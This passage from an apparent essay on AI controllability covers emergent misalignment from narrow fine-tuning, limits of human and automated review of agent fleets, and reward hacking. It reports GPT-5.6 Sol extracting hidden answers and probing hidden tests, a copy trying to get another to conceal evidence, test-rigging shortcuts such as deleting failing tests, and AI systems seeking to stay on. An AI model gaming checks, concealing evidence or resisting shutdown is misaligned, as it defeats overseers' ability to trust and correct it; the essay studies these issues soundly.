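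Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and tested for it in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each kind of answer and asked the resulting models 44 varied questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

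Models became misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the fields, but not after training on correct answers. One model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than absurd ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as much as the ordinary version, so fine-tuning did not cause the misalignment simply by weakening the safety training.

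The effect can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave no misaligned answers in one test before fine-tuning on risky financial data, but 40.7% of its answers were misaligned afterwards. The effect is also hard to predict from a description of the data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that in the original experiments, the same flawed code caused little broad misalignment when the researchers presented it as material for a security course. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selection of 5% of the bad data produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size produced only 20%.

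Preparing a model in advance does not seem to help much. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models originally trained on different data, including one whose developers chose the data to encourage good behaviour. That model behaved better at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

One explanation is that a model treats its training examples as evidence about who wrote them. Competent but harmful answers suggest a malicious author, and a model that changes its general picture of the author will write differently on every subject. This would explain why the security course made such a difference. But according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects. The paper also notes that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models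 trained on bad advice give directly harmful recommendations.

Chollet's claim that each fix corrects only one query is therefore too strong. Training in a single field changed behaviour in many others, and such changes can also be improvements. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, this time using harmless examples. After 200 examples, the model no longer gave misaligned answers to the test questions. Even examples unrelated to ethics or safety could have this effect.

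An operator may therefore be able to change a whole category of behaviour with little effort, but she can't tell beforehand how far a change will reach. Researchers produced most of these failures with deliberately bad data, though. When Wang and colleagues used natural data written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. These results don't suggest that training a model on good answers will make it malicious, but developers do have to test for changes well outside the field they were working on.

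### What developers can read inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to make neural networks less opaque by connecting their internal activity to ideas that people understand. When a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Wang and colleagues trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break down GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, only a few of which are active at a time.

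The researchers then compared the model before and after fine-tuning on bad answers and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. To find which of these affected behaviour, they artificially strengthened or weakened each and recorded how the answers changed. Ten had especially strong effects, and the researchers inferred what each represented from the texts that activated it most strongly. They labelled the most influential one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

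This feature was active in every misaligned model the researchers examined. Its activity sometimes revealed misalignment caused by a training procedure before the test questions did, so they proposed using such features as an early warning.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) locates the relevant pattern before any fine-tuning, in a small set of directions in the model's activations that four unrelated fields have in common. Removing this component from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while adding it to the model without fine-tuning produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. But removing it from the weight updates instead left the rate at 26.6%, and editing the weights after fine-tuning did not remove the tendency.

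Repairs by this route can also be incomplete in ways that are easy to miss. The researchers who had fine-tuned Llama on financial data tried to repair it by pushing its activations towards honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that one version of the method raised the model's score on an honesty test from 46.2% to 79.4%, well above the 56.3% it had scored before the harmful training. Yet 24.2% of its answers in the misalignment test were still misaligned, which an operator who checked only for honesty would not have discovered.

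Some models also write out intermediate reasoning, which people can read without special tools. After OpenAI's researchers rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, references to adopting a "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in its reasoning. Such references are useful clues, but they were not always present.

Developers can thus read some broad tendencies from a model's internals, and in some cases change them. Predicting from those internals how the model will respond to a particular request is much harder, and none of these experiments solved that problem. Wang and colleagues knew which behaviour they were looking for, had questions that brought it out, and closely studied ten of 2.1 million features. Researchers would not have that starting point for a fault nobody had thought of.

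### LeCun's view

LeCun, who left Meta and now chairs the company AMI Labs, thinks that language models are unintelligent and hard to control. Brown University (2026) reports that in an April lecture he called it "complete BS" that they will reach human-level intelligence. The description of Unsupervised Learning's podcast episode *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026) summarizes his view of them as "intrinsically unsafe". He made a similar point himself in a talk in Paris while he was still at Meta, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes. He called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design" and contrasted them with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning.

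LeCun's alternative is a system with a world model, which predicts how an action will change the world. People could specify the outcome they want, and the system would search for a series of actions that it predicts will produce it. He argues that a pure language model can't do this, so developers have to train it for every situation it may meet. In his view, a system that understood the world better would also be easier to control, which is the opposite of the controllability claim. AMI Labs is trying to build such systems, so he has a commercial interest in the comparison, and no one has yet shown that they would be easier to control.

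In his most recent statements, he sounds less worried about language models. He told Forlini (2026), for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents in the year's incidents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the incidents were entirely preventable. He blamed poor human oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the closed test environments meant to contain the agents. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers and that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, according to the Korean report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

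These statements are compatible if LeCun means that fine-tuning reduces dangerous answers without eliminating them for certain, and that people can use external safeguards to contain a model they can't make safe in itself. On this reading, he agrees with the controllability claim that people can keep today's systems in check, but he credits good engineering around the model and sees the model's limitations as one reason that engineering is necessary. His remark that the agents did exactly what people had asked may be true of the task they received, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted how they would carry it out.

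### Testing and narrow use

LeCun also gives a good example for the view that opacity matters little in practice. He told Manyika that all automatic emergency brakes in cars use neural networks, and that they have reduced frontal collisions in Europe by 40% since becoming mandatory there. A driver can't read the network, and it doesn't have to learn on the road to be useful. It has one job, which manufacturers can test thoroughly, and its output affects only the brakes. Its possible errors are also familiar, such as braking too late or for no reason.

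Defenders can generalise from such cases. People depend on many things whose workings they cannot inspect, and they need evidence only that these things work under the conditions of use. In his essay on cognitive automation, Chollet writes that AI is for problems that people can define very narrowly or illustrate with many precise examples. For such problems, testing can make up for much of what people cannot inspect. D'Amour and colleagues note that a standard test supports a promise about a model's average performance, provided future cases resemble the test cases.

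Fixed weights make such a promise more valuable, because the system that passed the test is the one that stays in use. If it kept learning, its operator would have to keep testing it. This advantage for prediction comes from freezing the weights after training, which developers can also do with an efficient learner. But an efficient learner might still adapt to its input, so the operator would learn less from testing its fixed weights. To that extent, poor learning makes a system easier to predict.

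A system can behave unpredictably even when its use is narrow. The eye-disease model had a single job, but its copies performed differently from one another when the camera changed. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every behaviour the use requires, for instance with new equipment, separate groups of patients or deliberately altered inputs. This works if someone can list the conditions that matter. Nobody can do that for a language model that accepts any request, and because of emergent misalignment, a fault introduced in one field may appear in another that nobody tested.

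An operator can restrict what a language model is used for. If a company uses one only to choose which of its twelve departments should receive a letter, the worst the model can do is misdirect the letter, however odd its internal rules may be. The operator can depend on the model because she has limited what its answers can affect, and the same limit would also work for a system that learned quickly.

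## What do speed and scale do to control?

A model that only picks a department for each letter can do little harm with any single choice, but it may make a great many choices before anyone checks them. Suppose a clerk and a program both start sending invoices to the wrong department, and their supervisor notices after an hour. At ten letters a minute, the clerk will have sorted 600 letters by then, while the program, at a thousand a minute, will have sorted 60,000.

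Large numbers have the same effect as speed. When one thermostat has its wires crossed and heats a room that is already warm, somebody soon turns it off. If a manufacturer sends a faulty update to a million thermostats and they all switch on electric heaters at six in the evening, the power grid may fail before an engineer has worked out why. A thermostat learns nothing, and neither does a typical computer worm or a simple trading program, yet all of them can do damage faster than people respond. The harm done before an operator steps in is roughly a product of four numbers:

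harm = systems running × actions per minute × average harm per action × minutes until they stop

Learning efficiency can increase the last number, because a system that adapts to its operator's moves may take longer to stop. But that number can also be large simply because the operator hasn't noticed a problem.

### Machines that outpace their operators

Wiener argued this in 1960, in the article that describes his war machine. He rejected the popular belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. He noted that machines work much faster and more precisely than people over a limited range, so they can outdo people at a task without being more intelligent. He allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might understand it long after it had finished its task, as when a driver reacts too slowly to stop a car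 from hitting a wall.

An off switch does not solve this problem, because an operator may have a working switch but lack the information she needs to know when to use it. Wiener compared her to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position. In another of his examples, a bottle factory runs at maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. The bottles pile up slowly by a computer's standards, but still faster than the owner finds out that nobody is buying them.

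Wiener warned about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete. He was writing mainly about machines that learn, and he thought learning made their strategies harder to foresee. But the argument from speed also applies to machines that don't learn, such as the car and the bottle factory. It depends on the action being hard to undo. A misdirected letter can be sent on to the right address, but a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.

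Speed threatens control when an operator can't predict the system well and is relying on being able to step in. But people can leave fast machines alone when thorough testing has shown what they will do. An automatic emergency brake is useful because it acts before the driver can, and people use pocket calculators without checking each digit.

### The people who watch

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, examined what human intervention requires. She wrote mostly about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers had automated whatever they could and left people to do the rest. That usually meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

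Taking over is difficult for someone who seldom does the job. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, but one who is out of practice may overshoot and make the process oscillate. She also lacks a sense of what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand used to come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. And because she has to take over when something has already gone wrong, she needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later operators would not have those skills.

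Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's experiments, published in 1950, as evidence that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. An alarm can detect changes instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write down the readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

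She also saw a difficulty that practice would not remove. If a plant uses a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and has little basis for even that if the plant brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

Bainbridge's evidence came from control rooms, and reviewing an AI agent's work is somewhat different. The reviewer has to decide on each proposed action, which should hold attention better than watching a steady dial. The problem of lost skill applies more directly, because a person who only approves code or contracts gets less practice at writing them.

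### When systems affect one another

An operator who can follow each system separately may still miss what they do together. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of what he called system accidents. In these, unlike in ordinary breakdowns, failures combine in ways the designers had not anticipated. He held that two properties make a technology prone to such accidents. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* defines the first, interactive complexity, as unfamiliar, unplanned or invisible sequences of interaction between parts. The second, tight coupling, is a lack of slack, so that a change in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene.

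Collins, in *Charles Perrow’s Normal Accidents*, retells an example that involves a coffee maker, a simple device that was part of a complicated airliner. A fire on board reignited twice during the descent and landing. The crew could not dump fuel and landed at night, 21,000 pounds overweight, without landing flaps or reverse thrust. The brakes caught fire and failed, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

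AI agents can form such a system when one agent's output is another's input. Suppose one agent in a company mistakes a supplier's price list for an order and files it. A second agent confirms the order and a third pays for it, all within a minute. The second and third agents did what their developers had planned. Chollet's argument that automation does only what its makers planned may be true of each agent, but nobody planned the combined result.

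Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that warnings and safeguards add complexity and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. He concluded that major accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable, though not necessarily frequent. That conclusion is hard to test, because its defenders can always say that a plant without accidents has not run for long enough. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for health care workers, calls the theory more pessimistic than its better-known rival, high-reliability theory. An operator can use Perrow's distinction without accepting his conclusion. For example, if the company holds every payment overnight, somebody has until morning to spot the false order.

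### How many reviewers would it take?

A company might run 1,000 agents, each taking one consequential action a minute, such as making a payment or changing a customer's records. If a person needs two minutes to check an action, checking every action would require 2,000 people on duty at all times. Because a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, the company would have to employ about 8,400 reviewers, before allowing for holidays.

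Now suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful. The agents take 1.44 million actions a day, so 144 harmful actions occur each day. If the company checks a random 1% of actions, it needs only 20 people at a time, but they will see an average of between one and two harmful actions a day, and none on nearly one day in four.

A screening program can do much better than chance. Suppose it flags the most suspicious 1% of actions for people to check, and these include 90% of the harmful ones.

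| | Check everything | Check a random 1% | Check the most suspicious 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers at work at any time | 2,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful actions a day | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| Harmful actions that reviewers see | 144 | 1 or 2 | about 130 |
| Harmful actions that nobody sees | 0 | about 143 | about 14 |

The accuracy of the last column depends on the invented figure of nine in ten for the share of harmful actions the program picks out. The company can't learn the real share by checking only the actions the program picks out, because the harmful ones it missed are among the rest. People would also have to check a random sample of the rest, which would need to be very large because there are only about 14 harmful actions among 1.4 million.

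The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action they check. If random checkers recognise only half, 200 harmful actions occur for each one they catch. Inattention might be worst under full review, because each reviewer would see a harmful action once in 10,000 checks, or about every eight working weeks.

Timing matters as well. A check that takes place before the action can prevent harm, but a check afterwards can only start a repair.

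### A thousand copies of one mistake

So far the example has treated the agents' errors as independent, like those of a thousand different clerks. But agents that run on the same model have the same weights, which makes them more alike than the 50 image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained separately. An input that misleads one agent will tend to mislead the others.

Suppose the 1,000 agents are so alike, and their situations so similar, that they all err together or not at all. Each still takes one harmful action in 10,000. But now a thousand harmful actions happen in the same minute about once a week, instead of one somewhere in the company every ten minutes. A test that measures only the average error rate would give the same result in both cases.

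In statistical terms, take n agents that each have a probability p of erring in a given minute, with a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two. The average number of errors is np, and the variance, which measures how far the number strays from that average, is

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here the average is 0.1 errors a minute. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 0.3 if errors are independent (ρ = 0), about 3 if ρ is 0.1, and 10 if the agents always err together. So when there are many agents, even a weak tendency to fail together makes bad minutes much worse.

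Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. They work from different instructions and files, and developers usually add some randomness to their outputs. But an attacker who finds a message that fools one copy can send it to all of them.

Shared errors also weaken safeguards that depend on a second opinion. If three checkers each miss one harmful action in ten and their misses are independent, all three miss only one in a thousand. If the checkers are copies with the same blind spot, all three miss one in ten. Using models from separate training runs may help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. The classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues studied differed from one another, but their average accuracy fell sharply on heavily pixelated photographs.

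Identical copies also have advantages for control. A developer can correct every copy by correcting the model, whereas a manager has to retrain a thousand clerks one by one. Shared failures are also easier to spot. When a thousand agents do the same wrong thing at once, a random 1% check will almost certainly include some of them. But the thousand actions have already happened, and if the cause persists, the agents will take 2,000 more during a two-minute review.

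### What happened to review at two companies

Software development offers some of the best evidence on how companies handle this problem, because developers commonly check each other's work and their tools keep a record. A developer submits each change as a pull request, which a colleague can comment on and approve before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output per engineer within a year with the help of AI.

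The company reached its goal. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

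Human review did not keep up:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests was also growing. If the percentages and the growth in volume are measured from about the same date, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment.

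A defender can point out that nothing obviously went wrong. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Reviewers did not simply approve AI-authored changes, which received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than similar changes by the same author in the same month. He and colleagues read the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that their measures miss hidden defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain, and that results from a favourable setting like this one, with unlimited budgets for AI tools, can't be generalised to the average company.

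The study recorded how much people reviewed, not how many errors they caught. Some of the research it cites supports Bainbridge's concern about lost practice. The ability to check and debug AI output is still concentrated among experienced developers, and prolonged reliance on AI can weaken it.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has gone much further in handing review to machines. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000. A second system looked at the agents' activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further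 automated review, of which about 50 reached a person.

A billion decisions in a month is more than 22,000 a minute. Spending two minutes checking each one would keep about 45,000 people at work day and night. Many of the decisions were probably trivial, so a sensible operator would want to check fewer, but the volume explains why she would use a machine to choose which ones people check. The published figures don't include how many harmful actions the monitor let through or how many harmless ones it blocked. Anthropic compiled the figures itself, though Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees'. Human control over these agents depends heavily on the monitors because so few cases reach people, and the question Bainbridge asked about alarms applies to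 the monitors too.

### What slowing down costs

Operators choose how many agents to run, how fast the agents may act and which actions need a person's approval, so a defender of the controllability claim can fairly say that speed and scale are human decisions. An operator who finds that she can't keep up can reduce either one, whether or not the agents learn efficiently.

Requiring human approval for every action removes most of the benefit of using agents. In the example above, 20 reviewers can check ten actions a minute, so the company would have to limit each agent to one action every 100 minutes and lose 99% of the agents' output. Approval points also add waiting time. An agent that needs one minute to prepare an action and two minutes to get it approved takes three times as long as before, even if a reviewer is always free.

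Slow review limits how much faster tools can speed up the work. If a change to a program takes four hours to write and one hour to review, a tool that writes it instantly makes the process only five times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a faster part will speed up a whole computer. The Decoder applies it to Anthropic, where human code review has become the bottleneck. A company in that position gains little from faster agents unless it hires more reviewers or reviews less. The software company that He and colleagues studied added reviewers but kept pace mainly by letting work bypass them.

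Bainbridge observed that if a person has to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even when a better method exists. This gives up part of the advantage of using a computer. In one study she cites, operators performed worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

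Automatic limits have fewer drawbacks when stopping is safe. A program can halt all the agents if payments exceed a set amount in an hour, and the company loses only some working time. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to stop. An aircraft in flight can't just be shut down, because someone or something has to keep it stable. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary. If designers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

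Operators can also require human approval only for actions they can't reverse. If a company's agents take a thousand actions a minute and one of those is irreversible, two people can check every irreversible action while the rest go ahead at full speed. But somebody has to sort the actions correctly beforehand, and whether an action is reversible can change. Deleting a file is reversible while a backup exists, but an agent may have deleted the backup a minute earlier.

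## What changes when a system is given an open-ended task?

In an open-ended task, the operator specifies a result and leaves the means to the system. A company can sort its agents' actions into reversible and irreversible ones only if somebody knows what the agents might do. That is easy when people have specified the actions, but much harder when the agents choose them.

Most machines aren't given open-ended tasks, because their makers have already fixed the means. In *Automated intelligence is not AI*, Grace (2020) compares toasting bread over a fire, which requires someone to keep watching and adjusting, with using a toaster, which holds the bread at the right distance from a predictable source of heat for the right time. Similarly, a rabbit-shaped mould replaces a chocolate carver's knowledge of what rabbits look like. Grace argues that people can solve a problem either with flexible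 intelligence in the moment or with an inflexible device that happens to fit the problem. The inflexible device is also easy to control, since the mould won't produce anything except rabbits, though one may be missing an ear.

### Making the tests pass

Suppose a programmer maintains software that calculates delivery charges. It has 40 tests, short programs that enter a parcel's details and check that the resulting charge is the one she expects. Three fail, so she tells a coding agent to "make the tests pass". The agent could do this in many ways.

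| What the agent does | Would she accept it? |
|---|---|
| Finds the fault in the calculation and corrects it | Yes |
| Replaces the calculation with published code that many companies use | Probably, if the licence allows it |
| Updates the expected charge in a test that still uses last year's prices | Yes, if the prices really have changed |
| Changes the expected charges to whatever the software produces | No |
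| Deletes the three failing tests | No |
| Adds a special rule for the exact parcels in the three tests | No |
| Alters the program that runs the tests so that it always reports success | No |
| Uses a colleague's password to copy a correction from a private folder | No, even if the correction is right |

Each of these can end with a report that all tests have passed, and her instruction doesn't distinguish between them. She could add a ban on editing tests, but that would also rule out updating the old prices. Whether an edit is acceptable depends on whether the prices have changed, which the instruction doesn't mention.

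She can't review the possibilities in advance either. If the job takes ten steps and the agent has five options at each, there are nearly ten million possible sequences. The instruction fits so many of them that something else has to determine which one the agent carries out. In a trained model, the choice depends on which sequences training has made more likely.

A human colleague would also have to fill in what the instruction leaves out, but would know without being told that deleting the tests defeats their purpose. A language model has learned much of this background knowledge from human writing, so vague instructions often work well. But developers also train models on results, and that training may favour methods a human colleague would know to avoid.

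### How training strengthens shortcuts

In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, a model attempts each task many times. A scoring program runs tests on each attempt, and training strengthens whatever the model did in the attempts that passed. If the scoring program checks only whether the tests pass, it rewards deleting a failing test as much as correcting a calculation. When a system earns reward in a way its developers did not intend, researchers call it reward hacking.

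A simplified calculation shows how a rarely used shortcut can become a model's main approach within a few rounds of training. Suppose that honest attempts at a set of tasks succeed 30% of the time, attempts that use a shortcut succeed 90% of the time, and the model initially uses the shortcut in 1% of its attempts. Each round of training multiplies the share of each approach by its success rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The odds of a shortcut therefore triple every round. The model uses it in 71% of attempts after five rounds and in more than 98% after eight.

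Developers can inspect attempts and withhold the reward when they find a shortcut. If h is the success rate of honest attempts, s the success rate of the shortcut and d the share of shortcuts that inspectors detect, the shortcut keeps spreading as long as

s × (1 − d) > h

With the figures above, catching half of the shortcuts only slows their spread, and inspectors have to catch more than two thirds to reverse it. If the tasks are so hard that honest attempts succeed only 5% of the time, inspectors have to catch more than 94%. Harder tasks therefore need better inspection, but they are often harder to inspect. When there are several shortcuts, training with partial inspection also favours the ones that inspectors tend to miss.

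This calculation simplifies real training. A shortcut that the model never tries can't earn any reward, and developers can punish shortcuts instead of just withholding the reward, which lowers the share they need to catch. But the calculation doesn't require the model to understand that it is cheating, and it doesn't depend on the number of attempts in a round of training.

According to an unsigned summary by AI Democratic Governance, researchers at Anthropic found that models that learned to exploit their training rewards (reward hacking) at the same time began to deceive, make false statements about their goals and commit sabotage. If the summary is accurate, reward hacking can cause the same kind of broad change as fine-tuning on insecure code.

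### One model with three scores

Reward hacking has become common enough to interfere with measurement. METR (2026), a non-profit research group, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR uses the results to estimate a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this length is the time a person would need, not the time the model runs.

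METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Elsewhere it packaged exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard software for running agents. The model's score depended heavily on what METR did with these attempts:

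| How METR counts cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and its tasks can't reliably measure horizons anywhere near 270 hours. METR judged from other evidence that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

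The highest and lowest figures differ mainly because they are based on different definitions of the task. The model is extraordinarily skilled if the task is to satisfy the scoring program, but roughly level with its competitors if the task is to do the work within the rules. An operator who gives it an open-ended task wants the work done within the rules, but may only be able to check whether the result satisfies the scoring program.

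GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, reportedly showed a smaller gap than GPT-5.6 Sol. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives METR's preliminary figures as 5.7 hours under the standard rules and 13 hours with exploits counted. These figures are less certain than those for GPT-5.6 Sol because the article is labeled "AI-generated".

METR drew some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had found undesirable behaviour in its internal use of the model and told METR about it, which suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to evade detection. This concern is reasonable, but it makes a fall in detected cheating hard to interpret. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another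 copy of itself to conceal evidence.

METR also thought that current models' lack of capability did more than their good behaviour to limit the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. That partly supports people who aren't worried about today's systems. The evaluation was limited as a form of oversight because OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

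### Goal-seeking without intent

Bengio's September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* explains the behavior of AI systems without assuming the mind with intentions that words such as "cheating" and "conceal" seem to imply. Bengio writes that a system "seeks" something in the way a plant seeks sunlight. He means only that trial-and-error training leaves the system acting as though it were pursuing what earned rewards. He finds this description useful because it helps people predict what the system will do.

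Bengio's explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate human writing. The people who wrote the text were pursuing goals, and the model picks up some of those goals by imitating them. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward chains of reasoning that lead to correct answers, actions that complete tasks in the outside world, and behaviour that human raters approve of. The rewards stop when training ends, but the behaviour they shaped remains. According to Bengio, the finished system approximately searches for the actions most likely to achieve its goals.

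A system can acquire those goals without anyone specifying them. Raters' approval is a vague target, and a model can sometimes win it by flattering the raters or keeping information from them. Bengio explains sycophancy this way, since text that tells people what they want to hear often scores better than text that is true. He also suggests that some goals arise because they help achieve other goals. A system that has been switched off can't complete its task, so staying on helps with almost any goal. He expects such behaviour to become more severe as systems become more capable, unless developers change how they train the most advanced models.

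None of this requires a system to learn efficiently. A slow learner needs more trials before rewards shape its behaviour, but developers can supply them, as they did in CoinRun. Bengio adds that a larger model searches better if it trains for longer. Developers can buy both size and training time, just as Chollet says they buy skill.

Learning efficiency may matter more when the model is in use. A coding agent trained on thousands of discussions of software testing can delete a test or add a special rule without any new idea. If the programmer blocks every familiar shortcut, the agent will have to do the work or invent a new shortcut, and a poor learner may fail at both. METR's examples don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol invented its exploits or adapted them from its training, but the result for the operator was the same.

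Bengio presents his explanation as a set of hypotheses. Its weakness is that an operator has to know what a system's training rewarded to predict what it will pursue, and this can be as ambiguous as it was in CoinRun. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, cautions against treating trained systems as seekers of reward at all, because rewards adjust a system during training and play no part in its later performance. Bengio accepts that rewards work this way, but he and Drexler disagree about how well one can predict such a system's behavior by treating it as a rational goal-seeker.

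### The proposal to build tools

If trouble comes from letting a system choose and carry out the means, people could ask it for advice, then decide and act themselves. Karnofsky (2012) proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, when he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Singularity Institute was a charity that aimed to ensure that any superhuman AI would have goals compatible with human ones. Karnofsky argued that it had overlooked a safer option, which he called tool AI.

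Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two programs with the same first step, which is to calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the data D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions scored well. His model for a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow it, ignore it or change the settings and look again. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it in nearly all software, so they can choose whether to build a tool or an agent.

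He distinguished this from an AI that wants something but is confined to answering questions. A tool in his sense has no wants to suppress. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to mislead anyone on purpose.

Karnofsky also considered the objection that a tool may need to act in order to gather data. He replied that the tool could work with the data it has, perhaps with a few safe ways of getting more, and recommend further collection to its user. Today's coding assistants test this reply, because they often have to run a program to find out why it fails. Running the program gathers data, but it is also an action in the world if the program emails customers.

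*Tools want to become agents*, a short post on the same debate, argues that even pure advice may lead back to agents. If someone asks a tool for the best plan she can carry out with her own resources, the tool is one of those resources. It may be cleverer than anything else she has, so the best plan may be to let it act. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute preferred to call the proposal a "planning Oracle". The name emphasizes that the machine already searches for a plan in the first step of Karnofsky's program. If that plan is too complicated for the user to understand, carrying it out herself protects her very little.

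### Pressure to hand over the action

The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave a fuller reply in 2016. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools will lose out to agents, first of all for economic reasons. People would rather arrive without driving than follow directions from Google Maps. Staying involved also takes up their time, and Gwern uses Amdahl's law to argue that a slow human step would cripple a high-speed trading system.

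Gwern's history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers, shows how the human contribution can shrink. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later players, some of them much weaker, left most of the play to the computer and chose among its suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, so a person who approved every move mostly added errors.

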